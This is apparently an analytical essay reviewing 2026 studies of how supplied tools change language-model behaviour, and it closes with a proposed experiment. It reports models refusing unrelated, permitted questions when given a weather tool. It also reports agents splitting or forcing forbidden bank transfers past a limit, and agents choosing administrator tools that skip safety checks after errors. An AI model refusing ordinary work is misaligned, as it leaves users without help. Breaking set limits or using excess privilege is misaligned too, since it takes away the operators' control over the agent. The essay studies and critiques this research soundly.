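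The losses were greatest in indefinite integration and geography, where the typical model got fewer than 40 per cent right. The researchers note that models did worst in subjects where the question came closest to the tool's function. For example, the integration tool could calculate definite integrals but not indefinite ones. Measurement doesn't fit this pattern. The tool was a unit converter, and one of the questions was how many metres are in a kilometre, yet the typical model got 91 per cent right. A converter could presumably answer that question, so the tool wasn't always useless.

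After using the tool properly once, Llama answered 65.2 per cent of the other questions correctly, up from 38.0, and Flash-Lite answered 39.0 per cent correctly, up from 23.4. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro did worse, and the researchers conclude that earlier use tightens the restriction for less affected models. But these declines are small, and each question ran only once per condition. Of the questions that Flash had answered correctly without the tool, it newly failed 81 and recovered 64, and chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in six.

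All six models called the useless tool less often after an earlier exchange in which they had used it properly. Llama's rate fell from 76 to 53 per cent and Grok's from 16.0 to 2.8 per cent. If a recent success made models repeat the action, their rates should have risen. The first call may have satisfied their curiosity, but they may also have called the tool less because the earlier exchange showed them what it was for.

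Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the six language models tested, judged whether the answers were right. Two of the other models are also Gemini models. A bias towards its own family might make the Gemini models look better than they were, but it would have hidden their losses rather than created them.

### What the tool format costs

Calling a tool also requires a model to write in a special format and then continue from the result. In *Are Tools All We Need?*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) call the resulting loss of accuracy the "tool-use tax". They took school maths problems, added irrelevant sentences to most of them, and introduced the parts of tool use one at a time.

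| What the model worked with | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning, no tool | 85.4% | 91.4% | 90.7% |
| Instructions in the tool format, no tool | 84.8% | 78.6% | 86.8% |
| A calculator that returned only a placeholder | 30.6% | 50.9% | 48.8% |
| A working calculator | 52.1% | 75.8% | 76.6% |
| A calculator that returned the answer to the whole problem | 89.2% | 93.4% | 82.2% |

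All three models did worse with a working calculator than with no tool. GPT-4.1-mini did worse even when the calculator gave it the answer. Depending on the model, between 90 and 95 per cent of the benefit of a working calculator over a placeholder came on problems the model could already solve alone, so the calculator mostly restored accuracy that the models had lost by following the tool-use procedure.

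The biggest drop comes with the placeholder, which the researchers attribute to the procedure of calling tools. This probably overstates the procedure's effect, because a model that requests a sum and gets a meaningless reply faces a problem that a real calculator would not cause. Comparing a working calculator with no tool avoids this problem. The irrelevant sentences did not cause the gap either, since it was at least as large on the original problems. On questions that required combining facts from several passages, the gap was only 0.6 to 2.5 percentage points.

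According to the paper's appendix, the runs with tools had to begin with a tool call. The tax is therefore a loss in performance from using a tool, and it isn't evidence about whether models are drawn to one. It is another reason a model might do worse when a tool is present, but it can't be the main reason for the lost answers in Paturi's experiment, because the instruction restored most of them without changing the format.

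### A bank with a transfer limit

Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, make the stronger claim that having a tool causes models to break rules they would otherwise follow. They simulated a bank that limits each transfer to $1,000 and forbids splitting a larger sum to get around the limit. They gave Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B transfer requests in three versions of the bank. In one, the models could only reply in text. In the other two, they had a transfer tool. One of these versions let forbidden transfers through, and the other blocked them.

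With the tool, Llama made or attempted forbidden transfers in 63 per cent of plain requests and 85 per cent of requests that called the transfer an internal adjustment. Mistral's rates were 0 and 76 per cent. Without the tool, Llama never gave advice that broke the rules.

The abstract reports perfect compliance without tools for both models, but the results section does not support this for Mistral. Without the tool, Mistral gave rule-breaking advice in 18 per cent of requests that involved arithmetic and 18 per cent of those that described an emergency. With the tool, its rate of rule-breaking actions was 57 per cent for arithmetic but still 18 per cent for emergencies.

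A more basic problem is that a model without the tool could not make a forbidden transfer. The rise from zero is therefore built into the design, and the researchers are comparing a model's statements with its actions. In a fairer test, the model would write a transfer order in both conditions, with software carrying it out in one and a bank clerk in the other. If the model broke the limit only when software would act on the order, the tool would be a plausible cause.

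The users also asked for the transfers. In the paper's example, a user wants to move $2,000 and describes the transfer as an internal correction. A model that uses the tool to send the money breaks a rule to serve the user's goal. This matters for safety, but the tool is not motivating the model independently of goals.

Some details of the results also need explaining. In one group of 100 runs, Llama attempted forbidden transfers in 82 per cent and completed them in 41 per cent. The researchers take this as evidence that outcomes understate risk. But the bank blocked such transfers in half of the versions that included a tool. If both figures count all 100 runs, the design alone would make completed transfers half as common as attempts. In the paper's example, the model makes two $1,000 transfers when the bank allows violations and one $2,000 transfer when it blocks them. Yet the researchers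 say that the two versions looked identical to the model and that its choices had no randomness, so its first tool call should have been the same in both.

Both models are also old by 2026 standards, and Mistral 7B is small. Even so, Llama's refusals in text poorly predicted what it did with a tool.

### Choosing the more powerful tool

An agent with several tools may be drawn to the most powerful one even if a weaker one would do. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 544 tasks, each with six tools that could each complete it alone. Three of the tools were ordinary and three had more power than the task needed. For example, a model asked to enrol a student in a course could use the registrar's system or an administrator's tool that overrides the usual checks.

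The first call to each ordinary tool returned a temporary error, and the second call worked. The powerful tools worked on the first call. The researchers counted a case as excessive if the model used a powerful tool before trying all three ordinary ones. Among the eleven models, Qwen3-8B did this in 64.9 per cent of tasks and Llama 3.1 8B in 55.9 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10 per cent.

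The models tended to avoid powerful tools in their first choices, even though these rates look like an attraction to power. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) ran the same tasks on eight models, which chose a powerful tool first in only 0.2 to 12.9 per cent of tasks. A model choosing at random would do so half the time.

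The errors accounted for most of the excessive use. When every tool worked on the first try, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B used a powerful tool in 8.1 and 6.1 per cent of tasks. With the errors, their rates of excessive use were 56.6 and 63.4 per cent. The researchers did not run the error-free version on the larger models. In the original experiment, GPT-5.2 started with a powerful tool in 5 cases, switched to one after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and switched after trying two in 35.

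Even after an error, it isn't clear that these models prefer powerful tools. Suppose a model starts with an ordinary tool and, after each error, picks at random from all six tools, including any it has already tried. It has a 1/2 chance of picking a powerful tool next, and a 1/3 chance of picking another ordinary tool that fails, followed again by a 1/2 chance of picking a powerful one. It would therefore use a powerful tool too early 1/2 + 1/3 × 1/2 ≈ 67 per cent of the time. Excluding runs that began with a powerful tool, the two Qwen3 models did so in about 53 and 61 per cent. Rather than preferring powerful tools after an error, they seem to have stopped taking a tool's power into account.

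The system's standing instructions also said that the model could try other tools if one failed, but didn't mention power. Qwen3-8B made excessive choices in 87 per cent of tasks where the powerful tools skipped a safety check, but in 37 per cent of tasks where they affected more people or records than necessary. Skipping a check is a natural response to an obstacle, while affecting more records doesn't help to finish the task.

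Parkinson and colleagues then labelled each tool with its level of power. Excessive use fell by up to 19 percentage points, but on most models the labels mainly delayed it. The share of tasks in which Qwen3-8B turned to a powerful tool too early fell by 16.0 percentage points, but the share in which it turned to one after trying each ordinary tool once rose by 12.3 points. This looks like an agent trying to finish a task, with a weak preference for less powerful tools.

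The result of one control condition is harder to explain by the models' goals. When the researchers replaced the labels with an irrelevant note about each tool's typical response time, the share of tasks that DeepSeek-V3.2 ended without calling any tool fell from 32.7 to 12.3 per cent. The tasks required a tool, so the extra calls were not overuse, but the notes gave the model no better reason to make them. This suggests that changing how a tool is described can make a model more likely to use it, even when the change is irrelevant to the task.

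The rate of excessive use depends heavily on the set-up. For Llama 3.1 8B, it was 55.9 per cent in the original experiment and 12.9 per cent in the follow-up, where the model often responded to an error by calling a tool that did not exist.

### Is a supplied tool evidence of what the user wants?

A model may call a useless tool because being given the tool suggests that the user wants it used. Similarly, a clerk might take a label-maker as a request for labels, and a patient might take a glass held out by a doctor as a request to drink.

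How strongly the tool supports this guess depends on why it is there. Suppose that 20 per cent of users want the model to use a certain tool on a certain question. Those who want this supply the tool 90 per cent of the time, and the others supply it 30 per cent of the time, perhaps because they needed it for an earlier question. When the model sees the tool, the probability that the user wants it used rises to

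(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 43 per cent.

If software attaches the tool to every conversation, its presence reveals nothing about this user, and the probability stays at 20 per cent. (The numbers are invented.)

This reading can explain both why one model calls a weather tool for no reason and why another refuses to discuss anything except the weather, since both may have inferred that their job is to operate the tool. A pull towards calling the tool explains only the needless calls. But Grok called the useless tool in 16 per cent of trials without losing any answers, so it evidently didn't treat the tool as restricting its job, though it may still have inferred that the user wanted a call. And Llama 3.3 70B still made many needless calls when Sun and colleagues told it that tools were expensive.

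The model may have simply learned to call whatever tool it has, without inferring what the user wants. This could happen if developers mostly supplied tools during training for questions that needed them. The model would then act as if it had inferred the user's wishes, but might keep calling the tool even when it had information that made that inference unreasonable.

### Separating an inference from a pull

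An experiment could give the model different explanations for why it has the tool while keeping the tool and the question the same. The explanations should not include instructions about whether to use the tool, because telling the model not to use it could suppress calls regardless of their cause.

The researchers would need to vary who supplied the tool separately from how well it was likely to suit the question, as in the table. If they simply compared a tool that the user chose with one that software attached at random, the random tool would also be less likely to be useful, so a drop in calls might only mean that the model had corrected a mistake about the tool.

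| What the model learns about the tool | Calls if it infers the user's wishes | Calls if it overrates the tool | Calls if the available action attracts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user chose it for this question | Many | Many | Some |
| The user likes it and attaches it to every conversation | Many | Few | Some |
| Software chose it as the best match for this question, and the user can't see it | Few | Many | Some |
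| Software attached it at random, and the user can't see it | Few | Few | Some |

Paturi's questions would suit this experiment if researchers removed any that the tool could answer. Each model should answer each question many times in each condition, so that researchers can distinguish a real change from random variation. They should count tool calls and lost answers separately.

The lost answers would also show whether a model had taken the explanation into account. Flash-Lite, for example, should stop refusing unrelated questions if it takes into account that software attached the weather tool at random. If a model's refusals disappeared but its tool calls continued, a belief about the user's wishes would not explain those calls well. If neither changed, the model might have ignored the explanation.

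A further condition could keep the tool's description word for word but add that the tool belongs to another program and that this model can't call it. If right answers still disappeared, the description would be enough to cause the loss, without any new possibility for action. If the model tried to call the tool anyway, the description would also be enough to prompt a call.

If a model kept calling a tool that was attached at random, the calls could still have other causes, such as curiosity or a habit rewarded in training. The researchers could reduce curiosity by showing the model exactly what the tool would return. A habit could persist however the tool's presence was explained, so ruling out past reward would also require comparing copies of the model with different histories of tool training.
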